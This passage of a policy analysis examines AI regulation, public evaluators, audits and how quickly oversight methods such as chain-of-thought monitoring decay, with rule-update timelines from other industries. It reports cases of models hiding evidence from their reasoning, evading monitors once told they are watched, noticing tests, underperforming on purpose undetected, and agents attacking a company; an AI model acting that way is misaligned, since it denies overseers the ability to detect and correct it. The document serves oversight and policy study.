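Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a reason to delay a ban, because the ban may target the wrong ingredient, but it is a reason to require nutrition labels sooner, because they produce information.

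They propose 15 goals on this basis, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, monitoring after launch, and incident reports. Nine of the 15 require documentation, and two more are meant to keep it from becoming a formality. Authorities would get the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so a company with much thinner records than its rivals would have reason to fear a lawsuit.

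In February 2025, none of the six countries surveyed, nor the European Union, gave courts that power. The United States had adopted only one of the 15 measures, a government institute for AI. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted measures on plans and incident reports.

The distinction is useful, but the process category is broader than the argument needs. It would include a law ordering every developer to use chain-of-thought monitoring, since that law governs how developers work, yet none of the 15 goals prescribes a technique for overseeing a model. Casper and colleagues say that process rules often have little downside. That is plausible for a duty to register a model, but much less so for a duty to use one technique when a better one may exist. Their case for acting early therefore supports reporting duties but has little bearing on mandates for specific methods.

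A named method does have one advantage for learning, because it makes results comparable. In the example of the three developers, the official could compare A, B and C because they had all run the same test. If each had chosen its own, the results would have had no common scale. But a regulator with access to the models could run the common test itself and leave developers free to use whatever works best for them.

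Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that reports will lead to heavier regulation later. If that happens, they say, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair reply to people who want evidence before regulation. It won't reassure a developer who expects officials to misread the evidence, and whether that worry is justified again depends on how skilled the officials are.

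### Public evaluators in 2026

Britain is the best evidence that a government can learn to test AI models without mandating any oversight method. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. Britain has passed no law on the most capable models, so developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. Britain's experience also fits Winter and Bullock's premise, since the government set up the institute in 2023 and has funded it generously for years.

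The American counterpart is much smaller. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The table compares that with other figures, using the IFP estimates and a presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. (NIST is the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.)

| Annual sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $11 million | CAISI's budget in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal |
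| About $15 million | CAISI's budget with a temporary loan, according to IFP |
| $26 million | A minimal centre running basic tests, on IFP's estimate |
| $28 million | The administration's request for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year |
| $84 million | A centre able to do all the "AI readiness" work in the administration's AI Action Plan, on IFP's estimate |
| £66 million | UK AISI |

IFP puts the cost of one technical post at about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, even if the centre spent nothing on computing. Hiring them would also be hard. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay stops at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even average AI specialists.

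The centre has also lost two directors and stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

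Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, which could make it more stable. But capacity that takes years to build, as Winter and Bullock assume, can disappear in months, and a reporting duty would not have kept the director in his job.

The European Union is the only one of the three with legal powers over developers of the most capable models. The developers' duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them, and the Commission says its AI Office used that year to collect information and hold technical discussions with providers. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August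 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

A company that ignores such a request or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed an academic specialist in AI safety and control to support its scientific work, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

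European law gives regulators access that a developer can't withdraw. UK AISI could lose its access if a large developer stopped cooperating, however good its staff are. The Commission can demand documents and test models whatever method the developer uses, so a government can get most of the capacity it needs from reporting and access duties alone.

### Who would do the audits

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so it will need firms that can carry them out. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test models at developers' invitation, but the Associated Press notes that developers can limit their access or stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

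The Illinois law will create few customers for auditors. Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies with published safety policies, some of which may fall below the law's thresholds, and Winter and Bullock expected the abandoned federal rule to cover about five. If the true number is between these, the law will create demand for roughly five to twelve audits a year, enough for a few specialised firms that would each depend heavily on one or two clients. The law bars payments that depend on the findings, but an auditor can still worry about losing a client that makes up as much as a fifth of its market.

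The Illinois audits may not need many AI specialists, because the auditor checks compliance, not the quality of the plan. Large accounting and certification firms do similar work in other industries, so they could probably take it on by 2028. Far fewer people can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills brought out everything the model could do. Illinois may well get its audits without adding many people who can make that judgment.

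The FRONTIER Act would create demand for expertise closer to what is missing, because its licensed assessors would have to judge how well developers reduce catastrophic risk. The EU is already paying for some of this expertise. The European Commission says the AI Office's call for tenders on AI safety includes a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. Such contracts support assessors without requiring developers to use a particular method.

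The government still needs skilled officials when it relies on outside assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to decide which applicants deserve a licence and when their methods have become obsolete. Winter and Bullock argue that every serious plan for private regulation of AI relies on a competent government office to supervise the private regulators. The Commerce Department's own AI specialists work in the centre that has no permanent director.

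### Duties without staff

One objection is that a mandate produces only paperwork if the regulator has no staff to act on it. Winter and Bullock partly agree, saying that state governments generally can't process detailed reports securely or make much use of them. They would prefer that a federal agency collect those reports while states require only published documents. New York plans to do better by creating a dedicated office, but the office will have to recruit from the same expensive pool of candidates as everyone else.

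One reply is that researchers, journalists and rival companies can also study published plans, for free. This is true of SB 53's safety plans, but not of the confidential reports that contain the most useful detail.

Casper and colleagues offer a better reply, which is that records last. A risk assessment that nobody reads in 2027 can still turn up in a lawsuit in 2030, and a developer who knows that has a reason to take the assessment seriously. But it also has a reason to write the assessment blandly. The law has to specify what the record must contain, including test results, or the record will be of little use even in court.

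The strongest reply is that a small team could read the reports from a dozen developers. At IFP's cost per post, ten technical readers would take $3.5 million a year. The objection does hold for a legislature that passes a reporting duty but won't fund the readers, and New York City's experience suggests that this happens.

A testing centre costs far more than a reading team, and IFP's estimate of that cost may be too low. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which frees the staff who built it for other work. If tests need major updates sooner, those staff never become free.

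## How quickly oversight methods are replaced or stop working

OpenAI's recent practice does not match IFP's assumption about how long tests last. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, explains why the company has dropped seven tests. Recent models had "saturated" four of them, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separated a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI replaced a fifth with newer tests and expert assessments. It dropped the last two, both in biology, partly because of design flaws. In one of these tests, early versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers to look for.

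### Superseded or decayed

Suppose a law requires a test that catches 40 of every 100 dangerous behaviours, and a year later researchers invent one that catches 60. The required test has been superseded, but it still catches 40, so the law provides the same minimum protection as before. Now suppose instead that new models detect the required test and behave well while it runs, so that it catches only 10. The test has decayed, and the minimum protection has fallen even though the law hasn't changed and every developer still has to run the test.

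When a better test becomes available, a mandate for the old one requires less than it could. But a developer who meets the old requirement is no more dangerous than before, and can use the new test as well unless the old requirement crowds it out. The mandate stops guaranteeing a minimum level of oversight only when the required method stops working. This usually happens because the models change, so a required procedure can fail even if its wording stays the same.

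Saturation, when models score at or near a test's maximum, is a borderline case of a test no longer working. If every model gets full marks on a hacking test, the test still shows that the models can do the tasks, but not how much more the newest one can do. A saturated safety test is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between two models. The new model may be that much safer, or the attacks may be out of date.

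The half-life of a method is the time in which it loses half of its power to detect or prevent bad behaviour in current systems. If its catch rate falls from P₀ to P₁ over a time t, and the loss is proportionally steady, then

half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(P₀ ÷ P₁)

A monitor that went from catching 80% to catching 20% in twelve months has halved twice, so its half-life is six months.

### From human raters to written reasoning

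The table shows when the main methods appeared and what became of them. Entries dated before 2025 are weak evidence of how well a method works on current models.

| Method | First shown | Adopted | In use in 2026 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | 2017 (history) | 2022, in OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT | In part, with AI doing most of the grading | Largely superseded |
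| AI-written feedback, in which a model grades answers against written principles | December 2022, at Anthropic (history) | 2023, in Anthropic's Claude | Yes, as a core part of training | Kept |
| Training on written safety rules, in which a model learns the rules and reasons about them before it answers | December 2024, at OpenAI (history) | From 2024, in OpenAI's reasoning models | Yes | Kept as one layer |
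| Chain-of-thought monitoring | March 2025, at OpenAI | By 2026 for OpenAI's internal work; September 2026 for customers who use Astra with tools | Yes | Decaying, but kept as one layer |
| Fixed sets of test questions | Before 2025 (history) | From 2023, in safety reports on new models | Yes, with frequent replacement | Single tests saturate, but the practice continues |

Newer training methods mostly replaced older ones. At first people compared answers, then models took over much of the comparing, and then the model itself learned the written rules. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI now usually does the grading, using a preference model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a written "spec" or "constitution". He calls this a core part of how companies make modern assistants.

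He also calls it brittle, because it depends on whether training covered the situation the model later meets. His example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training was supposed to instil. Gaps like these are present from the start rather than developing as the method ages.

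It is harder to tell whether human rating has become less effective as well as being replaced. Raters can't judge a proof or program they can't follow, and models write more of these every year. But measuring any decline would require running the same rating procedure on successive generations of models, and no one seems to have published results from doing so.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring from March 2025 to September 2026

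Chain-of-thought monitoring is the best case for studying how oversight methods decay, because researchers have measured it repeatedly. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, and detect when it was cheating on coding tasks. This could catch far more cheating than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

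Four months later, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which called the method a new and fragile opportunity. The paper gave two reasons why it works. On hard tasks, a model needs to write its reasoning down, because in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through the written text, much as a person needs paper for long division. On easier tasks, a model often writes its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to.

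They also listed ways in which the method could fail:

- Heavier training on results alone could let the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Training the reasoning to look good could make it a less faithful record of how the model decides.
- Training the final answers to look good could have the same effect indirectly.
- New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything.

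They recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read their models, a property called monitorability, and publish the results.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers gave a model a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. In others, they checked whether a monitor could detect cheating that they had confirmed by other means. They found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two large training runs, further training on results had not materially reduced monitorability, but OpenAI warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

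The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, described the method in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) as one layer of defence that "could be easily lost". It asked developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that have to write their reasoning down. It also expected standard designs to keep needing written text for long reasoning in the near future.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to misbehave covertly, it could often keep the evidence out of its written reasoning and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. In one test, it became harder to catch after testers told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

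The results were milder under ordinary conditions, where nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI scored monitors on a measure that roughly multiplies the share of bad cases they catch by the share of innocent cases they clear, so a monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores about 0.72. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap closed, though it remained in two of the environments.

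Part of the loss of monitorability comes from how developers choose to run their models. In its December study, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A developer could recover some monitorability by accepting this tradeoff, but would have less reason to do so if its rivals did not.

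Monitors that saw the model's actions held up better. In OpenAI's sabotage test, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could read both reasoning and actions. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI concluded from individual cases that some of this difference was an artifact of the test. In the clearest example, the score was higher for Astra because it was worse at hiding its violation. OpenAI also found that Astra couldn't secretly solve maths problems that required long written reasoning. This supports the claim by Korbak and colleagues about hard tasks, as long as those tasks still require writing.

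AI models now need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. UK AISI tested how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty in minutes. The longest problems that a model could solve with 50% success went from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. UK AISI had little time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

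OpenAI points out that Astra also misbehaves less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour probably explains part of the difference, since Astra also did better on other tests of whether it keeps to its limits. But a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags, so the count doesn't show how much of the improvement is real.

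### Why it weakened

Pachocki, a co-author of the joint paper, wrote three days after Astra's release that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the separation it had tried to keep between the reasoning and the text it supervises. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better basic training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

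Korbak and colleagues had described an indirect pressure close to the first cause and had warned about the other two. Their paper came out fourteen months before Pachocki's essay. People who doubted that the method would last were right that it would weaken, and they may have underestimated how quickly.

The model's design may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until the reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another author of the joint paper, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. If the report is right, OpenAI, a founding member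 of the Frontier Model Forum, moved away from the forum's recommended designs within eight months. Some researchers would now consider regulation to keep reasoning readable.

The decline is uneven. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compiles what three developers reported. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but found its reasoning legible and the model no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling that reasoning, after adjusting for length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier version, but also found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, so that measure improved.

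### What developers disclose about it

A regulator could follow the decline only if developers reported it in a comparable form. Davies and Oliver Guest proposed four indicators in the first version of this work, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. That version also asked developers to let qualified outsiders see the raw reasoning. By the November update Davies and Bearman counted five, because they had made access an indicator in its own right:

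- *Access*: qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the relevant details of the model's design.
- *Naturalness*: the reasoning is in language that a person can follow, scored from 0 to 4.
- *Faithfulness*: the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed, which takes several tests because it can fail in several ways.
- *Detection*: the share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor.
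- *Uplift*: how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

The order matters because a monitor can't catch intent in reasoning that doesn't exist or that nobody can read. Davies chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which he scored for informativeness, ease of checking and other qualities. About ten outside researchers commented on the top scorers. The middle of the scoring scale was undefined, so close calls rest on his judgment.

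Davies and Bearman then compared the latest reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the list. All three companies fully disclosed uplift but only partly disclosed the other four indicators, for instance by testing in a single domain or by publishing the result in a research paper instead of the model's safety report. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading, since all three companies reported four of the five only in part. The companies also define the terms differently, so nobody can use the published figures to rank their models.

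Disclosure worked in one respect, because OpenAI published bad news about its own model and journalists and a senator noticed. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe. This promise is voluntary, like the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped.

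Even the list of indicators needed revising within four months. After Astra, Davies and Bearman added details of the model's design, because a model can keep writing reasoning it no longer needs. They also replaced the measure of naturalness, which was the share of the text in human language, with the score from 0 to 4. A regulation that copied the July list would have been out of date by November, though every item on it would still have been worth reporting.

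In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the safety organisation Redwood Research wants companies to report how much computation their designs can do between one readable step and the next. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Outsiders could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs. The outsiders would review the evidence about every six months. Davies and Bearman suggest a report every quarter or with every new model. These intervals show how long people close to the problem think a measurement stays current.

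### Models that notice a test

Behaviour tests can also become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run.

If every test were worthless once the model noticed it, the share of useful tests would have fallen from 98% to 79.4%, much less than a halving. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model may notice a test without behaving differently. The figures come from different stages of one training run, so they don't show a yearly rate.

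Measuring test awareness also depends on chain-of-thought monitoring, because researchers look for signs of awareness in what the model writes. If models write less, the measured rate could fall while actual awareness rises. Korbak and colleagues had listed the detection of flawed tests among the benefits of readable reasoning. Losing chain-of-thought monitoring can therefore hide the fact that tests are becoming less reliable. A few days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it against signs of test awareness.

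### Estimates of half-life

The figures for Astra and its predecessors are good enough for rough estimates. One test measures how often a model can obey an instruction about its own reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. OpenAI treats success as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning might also be able to hide things in it. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The table counts the failures instead, because those are the cases a monitor can trust most. A generation is the step from one of these models to the next.

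| Measurement | Older model | Astra | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model failed to control, from GPT-5.5 (two generations) | 98.3% | 39.1% | 1.5 generations |
| The same test, from Sol (one generation) | 83.9% | 39.1% | 0.9 generations |
| UK AISI's version of the test, from Sol | 52% | 7% | 0.35 generations |
| Cases caught by a reasoning monitor when testers told the model to underperform and hide it, from Sol | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | About 0.3 generations or less |

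OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026 and its report on Astra on 3 September. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all came out within those six months, so the gaps between them averaged at most three months. At that rate, 1.5 generations is at most four and a half months.

These estimates are weak. The first three rows measure an ability that could help a model hide, but the monitors themselves may have lost less effectiveness. The last row measures a monitor directly, but only against a model that testers had told to hide. The formula assumes a steady loss, yet control rose much faster in the second step than in the first. The two versions of the same test give half-lives that differ by more than a factor of two. All four rows come from one company's models, and Google DeepMind's finding suggests a much slower loss for Gemini.

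Monitoring only the reasoning of a model that is trying to hide now seems to have a half-life of months. When the model isn't trying to hide, no single figure is possible because the loss depends on how long the reasoning is. For a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions, OpenAI's sabotage tests show nothing close to a halving, so a half-life can't be calculated.

Deliberate underperformance is the exception. On one set of test questions, OpenAI's regular monitor caught almost none of it from either Sol or Astra, even though the monitor could see everything. The method had never worked for this purpose, so its failure here was not a case of decay.

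The data don't allow an estimate of how quickly the training methods in the earlier table or fixed test sets as a group stop working, although a single test can stop working very quickly. OpenAI used the public hacking benchmark ExploitBench for both Sol and Astra, and Astra scored 100% even at its lowest setting. OpenAI suspects that some of the software flaws were in Astra's training data. It built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after that data ended. The test's design was still usable, but its contents had to be only a few months old.

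AI systems that do safety research could shorten all these periods. Pachocki says OpenAI's top priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on safety. If that succeeds, better oversight methods should arrive sooner and replace more of the old ones. But he expects the same systems to speed up AI development as a whole, which would also make existing methods stop working sooner. He notes that past progress on safety was closely tied to general progress, and he doesn't assume that safety will stay ahead. A legislator can't know which effect will be larger, but both would make a technique named in a statute go out of date faster than the past record suggests.

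### What has outlasted several methods

Outside evaluators have had access to developers' models through every change of oversight method since 2023, though what they examine has changed. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2023, when human-feedback training was the main safety method. In its 2026 review of risks at leading developers, METR read the raw reasoning of companies' internal models.

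Record keeping lasts for a similar reason. OpenAI had kept the tests and results from its December 2025 evaluations, so it was possible to see in September 2026 that something had got worse. Investigators can also recheck stored transcripts with a better monitor than the one that was running at the time. Incident reports don't depend on any particular method either. A duty to explain what went wrong would have applied to Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 and to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. It also applies when a method isn't in use. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

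These parts don't catch misbehaviour on their own, so a rule made up only of them would leave the choice of method, and the risk of choosing badly, with the developer. They can also go out of date if the rule describes them too narrowly. UK AISI had planned to monitor Astra through its reasoning summaries, but up to 80% of them were missing when it tested the model on long simulated cyberattacks. A duty to give evaluators "reasoning summaries" would have helped little in those tests, but a duty to give them whatever the developer's own monitors can see would have covered the raw text.

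## How long it takes to change a rule, and whether weak rules get stronger

Officials can rewrite a duty that is worded too narrowly, such as a duty to hand over reasoning summaries that a model no longer writes. Some rewrites take months, and others never happen. A rule's update interval is the time between revisions of its content. Suppose a required test loses half its power every year and the update interval is eight years. After three years the test will catch an eighth of what it first caught, and developers will keep running it for another five. Legislators can also loosen or postpone a rule, so a weak first law needs quick revisions that make it stricter.

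### The ways to change a rule

A legislature can pass a new statute, and an agency can write rules under powers that a statute gives it. Regulators can rewrite a code of practice together with the companies that sign it. Standards bodies, private organisations in which industry experts agree on technical specifications, can revise a standard that a law relies on. Some statutes require a review at fixed intervals or expire unless the legislature renews them. Under a plan mandate, the developer can rewrite its own plan, which is much quicker.

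| Who changes the content | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A safety plan under SB 53 | Publication within 30 days of the change |
| A regulator together with companies | The EU Code of Practice | About ten months to write the first version |
| A state legislature | California, from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | One year |
| Congress | Car emission limits, revised in 1977 and 1990 | Seven years, then thirteen |
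| An agency | 58 American workplace-safety standards | Nearly eight years each, on average |
| Standards bodies | European standards for high-risk AI | Requested in 2023, due in April 2025, late |
| An agency with a duty to review | American limits on hazardous air pollutants | A review at least every eight years |
| Congress, through an expiry date | A draft federal AI bill of June 2026 | Three years |

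The best figures come from workplace safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed the 58 major standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports an average of 93 months from the first public notice to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, a standard for scaffolding on building sites, took 19 years.

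OSHA spent much of that time gathering evidence, because courts require it to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that each affected industry can manage and afford the remedy. Its staff therefore visit worksites, usually only with the employer's permission. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year, and a formal consultation with small businesses adds about eight months. The agency's leaders serve for about three years, and new ones tend to change its priorities.

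When Congress or a court had set a deadline, as happened for nine standards, OSHA took about 55 months, roughly half as long as it took otherwise. But Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines don't explain all of the difference. OSHA is also slow for a federal agency. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it took 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would put EPA at a little over five years.

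The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its rules on plans and assessors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the department would also have to write a third set of rules in those 180 days, defining when a developer has changed a model or a plan enough to trigger new duties. Even the OSHA standards that had deadlines took about nine times that long.

The comparison is a little unfair, because OSHA regulates nearly every industry and the Commerce Department would regulate perhaps a dozen companies in one. The mine safety agency may be a better guide. It covers a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know most of what they need to write a new rule. According to GAO, the agency has issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody has challenged them in court. OSHA issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and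 courts blocked or overturned at least part of five. A regulator seems able to make rules quickly when it oversees a small number of well-known companies and sees them often.

### Review clauses in the AI laws

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department has no duty to advise on what those companies' plans should contain, and the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

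A clause in Europe's AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code of Practice, particularly as technical standards appear, but sets no interval for them. The code's first version came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline. Article 55 of the Act depends less on such reviews, because its state-of-the-art requirement rises as testing improves.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials narrow its coverage, but not widen it, without going back to Congress. According to the sponsors' summary, officials could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would let them release companies from the law as computing gets cheaper. They would need a new statute to cover a small developer that turned out to be dangerous.

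Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier version, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June before splitting it into separate bills. Its audit and transparency duties and its freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but the result depends on what happens if they do nothing. Under the June draft, if Congress did nothing, the federal minimum would have ended and the states would have regained their powers on the same day.

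The quickest channel remains the developer's own plan, which can get weaker as easily as stronger.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has already had to delay a duty in its AI Act because the technical standards explaining it weren't finished. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work inside medical devices, and leaves much of the detail to these standards. A company that follows them is presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

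In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The late standards delayed protection by at least sixteen months for people affected by the first group of systems. The postponement had a reasonable motive, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. Legislators needed only about eight months to delay the duties, while the experts had already spent more than two years on the technical detail. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models started on time because Article 55 states the obligation directly, so no company had to wait for a standard.

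### What tightens a rule and what hardens it

Accidents are the most obvious reason to tighten a rule, because they make legislators willing to spend time on it. Legislators can learn what to change from reports and test results, but usually not from public alarm. They also need an agency with enough skilled people to turn that information into a workable draft.

Rules become harder to change when people come to depend on them. Suppose a law requires all developers to run the same test for hidden flaws in code. Each developer spends $5 million on the equipment, and three firms earn their income from running the test. Then researchers invent a better one. The developers would have to pay for equipment again, and the three firms would lose their advantage. A large developer may even like the old test because new competitors have to pay for it too. Legislators who voted for the law may feel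 that they have already dealt with the problem. All of these people could resist the change even if they agreed that the new test is better.

A plan mandate leaves less to defend, because developers choose their own techniques. Audit requirements create an industry that wants more audits. This may help tighten the law, but auditors will tend to prefer more of the kind of audit they already sell.

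Voluntary improvement can stall a rule as well. In 2006 OSHA came under pressure to issue an emergency standard for diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had caused severe lung disease among workers in microwave-popcorn factories. Its officials told GAO that they could probably have proved the danger. But manufacturers quickly improved ventilation and replaced the ingredient, which weakened the argument that a new rule was necessary. This made workers in those factories safer but left OSHA without a standard for other factories. AI developers could similarly weaken the case for legislation by fixing a problem promptly after an incident.

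### A rule that tightened

American limits on car exhaust are probably the best-known example of a ratchet, in which legislators tighten a weak first rule step by step. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards* lists the limits by model year. For nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, the limit for new cars fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 2.0 in 1977, 1.0 in 1981, 0.4 in 1994 and 0.14 from 2007, less than a twentieth of the 1975 limit.

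The first rule was not weak, though. People thought the limit of 3.1 grams was nearly impossible to meet, according to Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA*. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress had ordered much deeper cuts within six years.

| Pollutant | Typical car before any limit | Limit that Congress ordered in 1970 | Model year when that limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 11 grams per mile | 0.41 by 1975 | 1980 |
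| Carbon monoxide | 80 grams per mile | 3.4 by 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 4 grams per mile | 0.4 by 1976 | 1994 |

Congress and EPA delayed the deadlines for the original Act's car emission limits by five years for one pollutant and eighteen for another. EPA's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions* (1999) describes Congress as tightening the limits in 1977, but the new limits were still looser than those in the original Act. For the first two decades, car emissions rules mostly moved slowly toward a strict target that had been set at the start. This gives supporters of a weak AI law little reassurance, because none of the state AI laws contains a target that becomes stricter over time. The EU came closer, with a year between its duties taking effect and enforcement beginning.

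From the 1990s, the limits became stricter than the 1970 figures. EPA's *The Road to Cleaner Cars* dates the next steps to 1990, when Congress amended the Act again, and then to 2000 and 2014. Revisions came eleven years apart on average, counting from 1970. That pace was tolerable for cars because exhaust gases do not adapt to evade measurement.

Two other features made the limits easier to tighten. First, they mandated a result, measured in grams per mile, so regulators could change the number without choosing a technology, and carmakers could meet it in any way they liked. No comparable number exists yet for hidden misbehaviour in AI models.

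Second, California could go further than the federal government. DieselNet's *USA* notes that the state's limits were historically stricter and generally came first. Other states may adopt California's limits in place of the federal ones but may not set their own. Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, and Congress and EPA could see how the stricter set worked in a large market before they acted.

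### A rule that froze

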